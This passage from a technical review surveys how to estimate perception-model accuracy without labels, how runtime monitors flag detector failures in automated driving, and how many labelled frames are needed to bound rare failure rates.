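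Yang and colleagues turned the score into an estimate of mAP by fitting a straight line to labelled datasets with altered images, as others did with dataset distances. They tested the line on real datasets that were not used to fit it. The average error for vehicles was 2.25 points of mAP, compared with 4.46 for thresholded confidence and 7.02 for the Fréchet distance. For pedestrians it was 3.29, only slightly lower than the 3.42 for a method based on entropy.

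The researchers found that the score worked with as few as 50 images but was only weakly related to accuracy on single images. They warn that it may fail when mAP is as low as 1% or 2%, because the detector then misses so many objects that it leaves too few boxes to compare.

Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (*Cumulative Consensus Score*, 2025) alter the image instead of the network and measure how well the detector's boxes agree across the altered versions. They report over 90% congruence with the F1 score on two labelled datasets, including KITTI. The method turns a metamorphic relation into a score, so it too overlooks people whom the detector misses in every version.

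### Prediction Consistency and Reliability

A detector usually generates many overlapping candidate boxes for each object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest confidence and discards the others that overlap it. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses the discarded candidates, so its method needs only one run of the detector. The method combines two scores.

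The consistency score compares each final box with the smallest box that encloses all the candidates overlapping it. Suppose a final box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the enclosing box is 52 wide and 100 high, with its centre 2 pixels to the right. Their IoU is 40/52, or 0.77. The method also measures how close the centres are, as 1 minus the ratio of their distance to half the final box's diagonal. Here that is 1 − 2/53.9, or 0.96. The box's consistency score is the average of the two values, 0.87.

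High consistency is a bad sign here because the image's score depends almost entirely on low-confidence boxes. With the settings in the main text, a box with a confidence of 0.4 counts almost fully and one with 0.6 hardly counts. If the detector keeps placing low-confidence boxes in the same spot, it is probably responding to something that isn't an object. Across datasets, higher consistency scores went with lower mAP.

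The reliability score is the weighted share of candidates that belong to confident final boxes, where more confident candidates have more weight. Suppose eight candidates with confidence 0.9 surround a pedestrian and ten with confidence 0.3 surround a doubtful shape. Each of the eight has weight 0.99 and each of the ten has weight 0.30, so the reliability score is 7.92/(7.92 + 3.00), or about 0.73. Higher reliability scores correlated with higher mAP.

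Yoo and colleagues then fit

estimated mAP = w₀ + w₁ × consistency + w₂ × reliability

to labelled, altered datasets. They tested the result with four detectors on ten vehicle collections and nine pedestrian collections, each time leaving out one collection and estimating the mAP on its unaltered images. They fitted the formula to two kinds of altered images. The augmented sets had random changes such as sharpening, rotation or a shift in brightness, and the corrupted sets had noise, blur, snow or fog at five strengths. The table gives the average error in points of mAP.

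| Method | Vehicles, augmented | Vehicles, corrupted | Vehicles, average | Pedestrians, augmented | Pedestrians, corrupted | Pedestrians, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 7.58 | 10.97 | 9.27 | 5.07 | 6.99 | 6.03 |
| Thresholded confidence | 7.12 | 11.22 | 9.17 | 6.13 | 7.11 | 6.62 |
| Box stability | 4.93 | 8.96 | 6.94 | 4.10 | 8.35 | 6.22 |
| Consistency and reliability | 3.54 | 5.69 | 4.61 | 2.89 | 4.26 | 3.57 |

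The new method has the lowest error in every column. Its lead doesn't seem to come from careful tuning, since it beat box stability at every setting the researchers tried. Box stability's error was 3.11, somewhat worse than the 2.25 in its own paper for the same type of detector and alterations. Yoo and colleagues found that box stability's published code differed from its description, and they had to modify the code to get close to the original results. The new method's lead nearly vanished when detectors had to find several classes of object, with an average error of 7.75 against 7.96.

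Every method did worse when fitted to corrupted images, although Yoo and colleagues consider these more realistic. This is probably because the line has to fit many datasets that are much harder than the ones it is tested on. The corrupted sets have mAPs from almost 0 to 40, while the unaltered vehicle collections all have mAPs above 25. Leaving out the sets with an mAP below 5 reduced the errors on vehicles from 5.69 to 5.16 for the new method and from 8.96 to 7.88 for box stability.

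The paper lists each detector's true mAP on the ten vehicle collections, which allows a comparison with a much cruder estimate. Guessing that a detector will do as well on one collection as it does on average on the other nine gives an error of about 5.2 points. That is better than box stability's average of 6.94 and not much worse than 4.61. Most of these collections are about equally hard, so there is little variation in mAP for a method to predict.

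An accuracy estimate should be most useful when the detector performs badly, but the evidence for that case is discouraging. On the hardest tenth of the images in each vehicle collection, the new method's estimates were off by an average of 13.1 points, and those from box stability by 13.9. Using a separate line for very hard datasets reduced these errors to 5.6 and 6.7 points, but the company could do this only if it already knew that the detector was failing.

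### Why every method needs an assumption

A short argument shows that no method of this kind can always work. An estimator receives a model, labelled data from familiar conditions and unlabelled data from new ones, and returns an estimated accuracy a. Imagine two worlds in which the estimator receives exactly the same things, so the inputs and the model's outputs are identical, but the true answers to the new inputs differ. The model's accuracy is A₁ in one world and A₂ in the other. Because the estimator returns the same a in both,

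|a − A₁| + |a − A₂| ≥ |A₁ − A₂|,

and in at least one of the worlds it is wrong by at least half the difference. If the model is always right in one world and always wrong in the other, the estimate is off by 50 points or more in one of them.

Given photographs, a person can usually rule out one of the two worlds by seeing whether somebody is on the crossing. But an estimator that could do the same would need the right answers, and could then replace the classifier. Garg and colleagues formalize this by proving that, without further assumptions, estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best possible one.

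The two worlds can both be plausible. Suppose the company has 1,000 labelled daytime images, 500 with people and 500 without. The classifier outputs "person" for 300 of the images with people and 50 of those without. On 1,000 night images, it outputs "person" 200 times. The table shows how many of the night outputs are wrong under three reasonable assumptions.

| Assumption | Wrong answers at night |
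|---|---|
| The classifier finds people as reliably as by day, and fewer are out | 16% |
| Each "person" or "nobody" answer is as trustworthy as by day | 27% |
| As many images show people as by day | At least 30% |

Under the first assumption, the classifier still finds 60% of the people and raises a false alarm in 10% of the empty images. To produce 200 "person" answers in 1,000 images, 200 of the images must then show people, so the classifier misses 80 people and raises 80 false alarms. Under the second, 14% of the "person" answers and 31% of the "nobody" answers are wrong, as by day, which makes about 275 errors. Under the third, 500 images show people, and with only 200 "person" answers the classifier misses at least 300 of them.

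Statisticians call the first assumption label shift and the second covariate shift. Garg and colleagues use these assumptions to show that a method that is correct under one must be wrong under the other, because the unlabelled data can be identical under both.

Each of the estimators in this section makes an assumption too, even if nobody states it.

| Method | Assumption | A case in which it fails |
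|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Confidence matches accuracy in the new conditions | The model is sure that a dark coat is a wall |
| Difference of confidences | Accuracy falls by as much as confidence | Accuracy falls but confidence doesn't |
| Thresholded confidence | The share of answers below the old threshold still equals the share of errors | Kinds of people absent from training |
| Optimal transport | Classes are as common as in training | Rain keeps people at home |
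| Box stability | Stability and mAP are related as in the altered datasets | The detector finds a few people reliably and misses the rest |
| Consistency and reliability | Both scores and mAP are related as in the altered datasets | A missed person produces no candidate boxes |

### When two causes occur together

Choosing the right assumption is not always enough, because conditions can change in two ways at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the data. In its example, a model predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Activity figures may drop because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database error replaces the figures with zeros even though the listeners haven't changed.

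The researchers tried two standard estimators. Reweighting gives more weight to labelled examples whose feature values are more common in the new data, which assumes that the population changed. Their version of transport works on the model's inputs instead of its outputs. It matches new records to labelled ones and keeps the labels, which assumes that only the way the data was recorded changed. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

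| What really changed | Assume no drop | Reweighting | Transport of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database error | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is true, but does worse than assuming no drop in accuracy when it isn't. When both changes occur, neither method does better than assuming no drop.

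Leest and colleagues reproduce each known fault in the labelled data and then reweight the result to match the new population. On twelve public datasets with simulated missing values, this reduced the average error in estimated F1 to 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for reweighting alone and 4.8 for assuming no drop. The experiments assume that engineers have identified every fault. In a twelve-week simulation of the music service, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of departing subscribers nearly doubled.

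All of this work used tabular data, but the distinction also applies to cameras. Raindrops on the lens are like the database error, because the people are still in the street, while emptier pavements are a change in the population. The company could add realistic drops and darkness to its labelled daytime frames, then give more weight to frames with few people in them. To choose the weights, it would need to know how many people were out on the rainy nights, which it can't learn from the detector's own count.

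## Predicting failures frame by frame during operation

The estimates in the last two sections describe a whole set of frames, and the company can take days to compute them. A car on a rainy street needs a check on the detector's output for each frame as soon as it is recorded. A runtime monitor runs alongside the detector and warns when the detector's output may be wrong. At 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres every second, so even a correct warning can easily come too late.

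Most monitors score each frame, or each few seconds of driving, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. To compare monitors without picking a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen good frame. It is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for one that guesses.

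### Designs from 2020 to 2024

SelfOracle, introduced by Stocco, Weiss and colleagues in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), uses only the camera image. Like Löhdefink and colleagues' dataset measure, it relies on an autoencoder, but it scores images as they arrive. The researchers trained it on images from a simulated car in sunny weather. The score is the mean squared error of the rebuilt image, averaged over the last few frames so that a single odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.

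Setting the threshold takes no examples of failure. The researchers fitted a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on sunny images. They then chose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and set the threshold at

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

where F(x) is the share of the fitted curve below x. On one set of images the average error was about 0.038. Allowing 5% false alarms puts the threshold at 0.056, and allowing 1% puts it at 0.065.

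In the tests, the car drove through darkness, rain, snow and fog, and the simulator served as the oracle, recording every crash and every departure from the road. An alarm counted only if it came about four seconds before the failure. With the chosen false-alarm rate, ε, at 5%, the best version predicted 405 of 526 failures (77%). It raised false alarms in 4.6% of the normal three-second windows in sunny weather, but in 12% of the normal windows in the altered conditions. A developer who sets the threshold on daytime images therefore doesn't know how many false alarms to expect on a rainy night.

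A monitor can also learn from the detector's past mistakes. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, trained a second network to predict, from the detector's internal activations over ten frames, which of five ranges the mAP for those frames falls into. A predicted mAP below 0.4 triggers the alarm. They used ten frames because a tiny change of viewpoint can sharply change a single frame's mAP.

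They trained the detector on one driving dataset and the monitor on a second, then tested on a third. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor caught 88% to 95% of the low-scoring windows. It took 3.3 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 28 for the detector. The 95% figure is doubtful because the paper also reports, for the same combination of datasets, a contradictory false-alarm rate of 10.9% when catching 95% of the windows.

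This design needs labelled frames on which the detector fails, preferably from conditions the detector wasn't trained for. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) tested a single-frame monitor trained only on the detector's own dataset. Its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 on that dataset but 0.59 to 0.86 on another.

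In *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation*, Klingner, Bär and colleagues monitor a network that assigns a class to every pixel. The car can't check those classes, so the network also estimates how far away each pixel is, which the car can check with its lidar. The monitor calculates the share of lidar-measured pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the measurement. A fitted curve converts this share into a predicted segmentation score, the mean IoU over all classes. The researchers did not set an alarm threshold.

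They fitted the curve to 50 labelled images with added noise or deliberately misleading pixel changes and tested it on 150 others. The prediction was off by 5.33 points on average, which is a lot for a network that scored 39 on clean images. The method works because noise makes the distances and the classes less accurate together. On clean images, the accuracy of one was only weakly related to the accuracy of the other. The method would therefore probably detect errors caused by raindrops on the lens, but not a failure to recognise a person in a dark coat in an otherwise clear image.

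The fourth design measures how much repeated predictions for the same image differ. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares two versions of this design on a network that steers a simulated car. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with the kind of dropout used in the box-stability test. A deep ensemble runs several copies of the network, each trained from different random starting weights. In both, a large spread in the steering angles means high uncertainty, and a Gamma curve fitted to the uncertainty measured on sunny drives sets the threshold.

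The researchers used 265 simulated failures, some caused by bad weather and others by deliberately damaged networks driving in sunshine. The table shows results averaged over warnings given one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Monitor | Alarms that were right | Failures caught | Caught with damaged networks | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 92% | 2.5 ms |
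| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 93% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 95% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 57% | 12.8 ms |

Small ensembles look like the best choice here, since five networks caught as many failures as fifty and ran seven times as fast. However, each network was small and only had to keep a car on an empty track. Five copies of a full-size pedestrian detector would need far more computing power.

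SelfOracle's precision was 60% in this study but 28% in the paper that introduced it. Precision depends on how common failures are in the test as well as on the monitor, and failures were very common in this study's simulations.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the detector fails on 1 frame in 1,000, and a monitor catches 95% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of good frames. In 100,000 frames, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 failures and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 good frames. So 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are real.

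At 30 frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 1.5 false alarms every second. For half of the alarms to be real, that rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Catching more failures would hardly raise the share of real alarms. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, only 2% of alarms would be real even for a monitor that caught every failure.

An alarm is still informative, because the probability of a failure is 1.9% with an alarm and about 0.005% without one, compared with 0.1% overall. How the car should react to a 1.9% probability depends on the downsides of each possible reaction.

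### Tests on driving data in 2026

The most realistic recent test gives worse figures than the example. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on the nuScenes dataset. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one labelled road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car. This criterion is closer to what a driver cares about than a low mAP, which averages over many objects and can hide one missed pedestrian.

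The monitor, TRIM, summarises each channel of the detector's internal activations with five numbers, such as the mean and the maximum. A small network then takes as input the summaries for four frames covering 1.5 seconds. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15%) were errors. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported rates.

| Errors caught | Good frames flagged | Alarms that are right | Right if 1 frame in 1,000 were an error |
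|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% | 0.1% |

When TRIM is set to catch 95% of errors, an alarm raises the probability of an error only from 15% to 18%. This small increase strongly supports Yatbaz and colleagues' conclusion that TRIM is better used alongside other evidence than as an alarm on its own.

They also tried using the detector's highest confidence score, treating low confidence as a warning. This did worse than guessing (AUROC 0.436), probably because busy scenes contain more people to miss and also more objects that the detector finds with high confidence.

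Camera detectors seem somewhat easier to monitor. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) compares four monitors on two detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, and two datasets. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed any labelled object. Three monitors use the detector's confidence scores or its last internal layer. The fourth, LFA, uses several layers and learns a weight for each. The table shows each monitor's AUROC.

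| Dataset and detector | Confidence scores | Last layer | Last layer, filtered | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| BDD, DETR | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| BDD, Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

LFA has the highest AUROC in every row, although its lead on BDD, the more varied dataset, is small. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a good threshold. With DETR on KITTI, LFA missed 21% of the error frames at the threshold used, while the plain last-layer monitor missed 6%.

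With Faster R-CNN on BDD, LFA caught 97% of the error frames, and its reported scores imply that 69% of its alarms were correct. Its AUROC is almost the same as TRIM's (0.72 against 0.70), so these results probably look far better than TRIM's mostly because error frames were much more common in the BDD test.

Many of these designs assume that a network's internal activations reveal errors that its output does not. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this assumption in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, using LaneSegNet, which maps lanes, and VAD, which plans the car's path. For each network, they trained one monitor on internal activations and another on information available outside the network, such as the predicted lanes or the planned path and the car's speed. The monitors trained on outside information did better, with an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.780 for LaneSegNet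 and 0.924 against 0.868 for large errors in VAD's path. Adding the activations to the outside information did not clearly improve the results.

The LaneSegNet result may not carry over to missed pedestrians, because the test scored only lanes that the network had found, and a missed person leaves no box for an output monitor to examine. TRIM's comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because its output-based baseline was a single confidence score rather than a trained monitor. A fairer comparison would use a monitor trained on the number, size and position of all the boxes.

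Advani and colleagues also measured how unusual VAD's internal representation of the scene was compared with its training data. This measure was almost useless for predicting large path errors or collisions, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53. As with dataset distances, an unfamiliar scene doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong output. SelfOracle's good results came from simulations in which bad weather both made the images look unusual and caused the car to leave the road.

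### Pooling over time

Waiting for several frames to agree should remove many false alarms. Suppose the monitor in the base-rate example raises an alarm only if it flags at least three of the last five frames. If its mistakes are independent from frame to frame, the false-alarm rate for a group of five is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%,

and it catches 99.9% of failures that last for all five frames. If 1 group in 1,000 contains such a failure, 46% of the alarms are now real, up from 1.9%. The wait is about a sixth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels a little over two metres.

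In practice, a monitor's mistakes in consecutive frames are correlated. If a reflection on wet asphalt causes an error in one frame, it will probably do so in the next four. In the worst case, all five frames get the same result and the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. TRIM's results are closer to this case than to independence. Using four frames instead of one reduced false alarms from 82% to 76% of good frames when the monitor had to catch 95% of errors, and raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704.

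Waiting longer gives steadier results, but they soon arrive too late to be useful for braking. Klingner and colleagues cut their average error from 5.33 points to 3.88 by pooling three frames ten seconds apart, and to 3.02 with eleven frames. Part of the gain arises because an average over eleven images varies less than a single score and is easier to predict. The delay is 10 seconds with three frames and 50 seconds with eleven. In 50 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels almost 700 metres. The researchers consider these delays acceptable for slow changes such as nightfall. A car could use a slow monitor to decide whether to leave the motorway and a fast one to decide whether to slow down.

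Pooling also hides short failures. If the detector misses a pedestrian for only two frames, the three-of-five rule will usually raise no alarm. This is mostly harmless, because two frames last a fifteenth of a second.

Some monitors try to predict failures before they happen, to allow more time to respond. A version of TRIM predicted errors half a second ahead as well as it detected current ones, and errors 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well (0.687 against 0.692). Yatbaz and colleagues point out that lasting errors may explain part of this. If the detector is missing a parked van now, it will probably still miss it half a second later, so a monitor can predict the later error correctly just by detecting the current one.

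### What the car does on an alarm

Most studies don't examine what should happen after the monitor raises an alarm. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, survey the usual reactions, which are to switch to a simpler controller, hand over to a human driver or brake hard. A simpler controller is hard to build because it also has to locate pedestrians. Handing over is dangerous when the driver would have to react fast, and an emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

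In the base-rate example, there are about 53 false alarms for every real one, so a reaction is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 53 times as much harm in a real failure as it causes in a false alarm. Emergency braking would often fail this test. Easing off the accelerator might pass it. With the half-second reaction and wet-road braking assumed earlier, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 31 metres to 13. But a car that eased off 1.5 times a second would drive slowly everywhere, so the company would do better to lower its speed limit on rainy nights and save the cost of the monitor.

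*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a monitor by both the safety it adds and the availability lost through unnecessary interventions. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines two monitors, one for the system's functions and one for anomalies, and aims to keep the car running after a perception fault instead of stopping it.

Other reactions are meant to repair the output. Ferreira and colleagues list using software to remove fog or water drops from the image, switching to a backup sensor, and replacing an uncertain "car" or "truck" with the broader "vehicle". The car can also save the flagged frames for people to label later. This is the only use in which a false alarm wastes little more than some labelling time.

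### Failures that the monitor shares

A monitor that misses the same people as the detector adds little, just as two detectors with correlated errors do. Suppose that in 40% of the detector's failures the monitor has the same blind spot and flags the frame no more often than a good one. It then catches

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%

of all failures. It misses 41% instead of 5%, which is eight times as many. If the developers measured the 95% on labelled frames that rarely showed such cases, they would have no idea.

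Each design can miss certain failures. A monitor that uses the detector's activations has the same trouble with dark coats as a dataset distance based on those activations. Copies in an ensemble share their training data, so they can all be wrong with high confidence on the same frame. Checking distances against lidar adds outside information, but only about distance.

SelfOracle has trouble predicting failures early when the network is damaged but the images look normal. In tests of damaged networks in sunny weather, it caught 82% of failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead, perhaps because the view becomes unusual only once the car has begun to leave its lane.

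The ensembles did much better on the same drives, but Grewal and colleagues built them from newly trained networks that drove well, and appear to have run them on images recorded while the damaged networks were driving. The result is therefore better evidence that sound networks can monitor a faulty one than that a faulty network can detect its own faults. Such monitoring is useful only if the company has sound networks that it isn't already using to drive.

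### Testing the monitor

A monitor predicts whether the detector is right or wrong, so testing the monitor raises the oracle problem again. When failures are rare, one of the monitor's two error rates, the false-alarm rate, is easy to estimate. In the base-rate example, the monitor flags 5.09% of all frames, which is close to its false-alarm rate of 5%, so the company can estimate that rate by counting alarms on unlabelled daytime frames.

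This shortcut fails on rainy nights. If the monitor flags 41% of the frames, the detector may be failing on 40% of them, or the monitor may be reacting to harmless reflections. Someone has to look at a sample of the flagged frames to find out which.

To measure how many failures the monitor catches, the tester needs known failures. A simulator can provide them, as it did for SelfOracle, or the tester can create them, which engineers call fault injection. The tester can add noise or fog to labelled frames until the detector misses people, or damage the network itself. If the monitor compares the detector's boxes with lidar, the tester only has to delete the box around a clearly visible pedestrian and check whether the alarm goes off. This takes a quick look at the frame instead of reference labels, but a deleted box is a much more obvious error than a failure to detect someone who was hard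 to detect.

Labelling errors can distort tests of monitors. Some of LFA's false alarms on KITTI came from frames in which the detector had found distant vehicles or a bicycle that nobody had labelled. Keser and Knoll suggest that LFA can help find such missing labels, but the alarms were still false because the detector had found the objects. Missing labels matter more when the detector and the labellers both overlook a pedestrian and the monitor raises an alarm, because the test then counts a correct warning as a false one.

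A monitor can also get a good overall score by recognising hard situations instead of errors. Advani and colleagues found that VAD often chose the wrong heading in turns but rarely on straight roads. A monitor given only the driving command, such as "turn left", reached an AUROC of 0.795. On sharp curves, where most of these errors occurred, every monitor performed close to chance. The company would have the same problem if it tested a monitor on a mixture of day and night frames. An alarm that responded only to darkness would score well, but it would stay on throughout a rainy night.

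## How many labelled samples and driven miles are enough

The company can also pay people to label a small random sample of its rainy-night frames. It needs few labels to tell whether the detector finds 90% of pedestrians on those nights or only 60%. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) give the standard formula for the variance of a success rate measured over n independent tests, θ(1 − θ)/n, where θ is the probability that each test succeeds. Suppose labellers mark 100 pedestrians, each in a different scene, and the detector found 60 of them. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 0.05, so recall is probably between 0.50 and 0.70, and a few hours of labelling would be enough to rule out 0.90.

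It takes far more labels to show that a failure is rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose the detector fails on each frame with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n frames without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. The company therefore needs about 30,000 labelled frames without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and more if failures occur.

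| Failures found | Frames needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

A detector that is only slightly better than required will usually fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000 frames, its chance of getting through 30,000 frames without a failure is 22%. Even at 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

One in 10,000 is also a lenient target. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 10,000 frames in under six minutes. The company would need 324 million labelled frames to show that the detector fails on less than one frame per 1,000 hours. Griffin and colleagues' estimate for an annotation service implies a price of 66 cents per image, so 30,000 frames would cost about $20,000 and 324 million would cost over $200 million. People would also have to recheck every apparent failure, since ordinary labels contain far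 more than one error per 10,000.

The company has only 10,000 rainy-night frames. If it labelled them all and found no failures, it would know that the detector had worked on those frames, but the bound on the failure rate for future rainy nights would still be 3 in 10,000 at best.

### Why consecutive frames count for little

This arithmetic assumes independent tests, but a detector's errors tend to persist from frame to frame, and 30,000 consecutive frames are just 17 minutes of video. Let m be the number of frames from each scene and ρ the correlation between the results for two frames of the same scene. The n frames are then worth roughly

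n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 30,000 frames come from 100 scenes of ten seconds each, so m is 300, and ρ is 0.5. They are worth about 200 independent frames, and if none of them shows a failure, the upper bound is about 1.5%, not 0.01%.

Labelling more frames per scene hardly helps, because with this correlation no scene can give more information than two independent frames. The company should label one frame from each of many scenes. It should also record on many nights, since scenes from one night share rain conditions and dirt on the lens.

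### Looking where failures are likely

Most labels in a random sample confirm that the detector was right. A company can find more failures by concentrating its labelling on suspicious frames, but it then has to correct for oversampling them when it estimates the error rate.

Suppose a runtime monitor flags 1,000 of the 10,000 frames. Unknown to the company, the detector fails on 40% of the flagged frames and 1% of the others, which is 4.9% overall. A random sample of 400 frames would contain about 20 failures and estimate the overall rate with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. If the company instead labels 200 frames from each group, it finds about 80 failures among the flagged frames and 2 among the others. The raw failure rate, 82 in 400, is far too high, so the company weights each group by its share of all frames:

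0.1 × 80/200 + 0.9 × 2/200 = 4.9%.

This is called stratified sampling. The standard error is 0.7 points, which would take almost 900 labels with random sampling.

Importance sampling gives each frame its own probability of selection. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, use this estimate of the failure rate:

(1/nN) × (z₁/π₁ + … + zₙ/πₙ).

Here N is the number of frames available and n the number of draws. For each frame drawn, z is 1 if the detector failed and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of selecting that frame in a single draw. Each failure is weighted by the average selection probability divided by the frame's own, so a failure on a frame with a tenth of the average probability counts as ten failures. In a sample of 200, one such failure raises the estimate by 5 percentage points. Importance sampling that favours frames where the model is uncertain is therefore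 least reliable when the model makes confident mistakes.

*DeepSample* compares eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers. One comes from *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019), which picks a sample whose internal activations resemble those of the whole collection. Another is DeepEST, from the 2021 paper, which makes 80% of its draws with weights that favour suspicious images and the rest at random. The table shows the average number of failures among 200 labelled images. The last three methods in the table treated low confidence as suspicious.

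| Method | Handwritten digits | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Representative (2019) | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Stratified | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Importance sampling | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

The gain in failures found is large, but the accuracy estimates improved much less. Guerriero and colleagues conclude that most of the methods, including plain random sampling, estimate accuracy about equally well. The two exceptions were DeepEST, whose estimates were worse, and a method that first picks a group of images by suspicion and then picks an image from that group at random. Confident mistakes made the second method's estimates jump, and in three cases its error was smaller with 50 labels than with 800.

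The 2021 paper reported that DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing sampling methods, but in these later tests it found 1.7 to 5.5 times as many as random sampling. The classifiers in the later tests were wrong on 5% to 43% of images, so even a random sample contained many failures. The advantage may be greater for a more accurate model, but none of these experiments tested a model with a failure rate close to 1 in 10,000.

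*DeepSample* also tested two networks that steer a car from camera images, counting errors of at least 12.5 degrees. When importance sampling favoured frames whose activations were rare in the training data, the average number of such errors in 200 frames rose from 18 to 33 for one network and from 10 to 32 for the other. The number changed little when sampling favoured frames that an autoencoder reconstructed poorly.

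*Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) suggests using the labels collected to estimate a model's accuracy to improve the model as well. This gets more use out of expensive labelling, but the estimate then applies only to the old model. Testing the retrained model requires new labels.

### An automatic judge, corrected with labels

Another way to save labels is to let a program judge every output and have people check only some of its verdicts. Guerriero, in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, built such a judge in 2020 and called it a test oracle surrogate. It reports a failure when an output breaks any of three kinds of rules:

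- Rules that follow from knowledge of the task. For example, a car has failed if its proximity alarm is on and it is moving faster than 0.1 km/h.
- Rules that a program extracts from the labelled training data.
- Patterns in the model's own behaviour that have accompanied errors before.

Guerriero tested the surrogate on a classifier of handwritten digits, using 20,000 images in each of five runs. The classifier was right on 96.0% of images on average. The surrogate's estimate was 92.3%, and the estimate from a majority vote among three networks was 98.6%. The vote therefore underestimated the error rate, at 1.4% instead of 4.0%, presumably because the networks made some of the same mistakes.

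Guerriero prefers the surrogate because its estimates are conservative, which is reasonable for safety. But its estimated error rate was almost twice the true one, and its task rules relied on knowing whether each image showed a digit below 5. That information comes from the correct answer, which a tester on the road would not have.

A small labelled sample can correct either kind of bias. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference. The tester runs the judge on all the data, then adds the average difference between the true result and the judge's verdict on a random labelled subset:

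estimated failure rate = judge's rate on all frames + average of (true result − judge's verdict) on labelled frames.

Suppose a large model in the company's data centre checks the detector's output on all 10,000 rainy-night frames and flags 2,000 of them, or 20%, as failures. People then label 400 of the 10,000 frames, chosen at random from different scenes. The model had flagged 90 of those 400, including 20 false alarms, and had missed 12 real failures. The correction is (12 − 20)/400, or −2 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 18%.

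The labels alone give a failure rate of 20.5% (82 of 400). By chance, the sample contained a higher share of difficult frames than the full set, since the judge reported failures on 22.5% of the sample but only 20% of all frames. The combined estimate corrects for this. Its 95% margin is about ±2.9 points, compared with ±4.0 for the labels alone, so it is as precise as an estimate from about 760 labels alone.

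The judge doesn't have to be accurate or independent of the detector. If both miss people in dark coats, those failures turn up in the labelled frames and enter the correction. However, a bad judge makes the estimate less precise. In this example, one that was wrong on more than about 15% of frames would make it less precise than an estimate from the labels alone, unless the tester gave the judge's verdicts less weight.

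Ruling out rare failures still takes many labelled frames. If the judge misses 1 failure in every 10,000 frames, a labelled sample of 400 will almost certainly contain none of these misses. The rule of three applies to the judge's misses too, so the company would still need about 30,000 labelled frames to show that the judge misses fewer than 1 in 10,000.

### How many miles without a death

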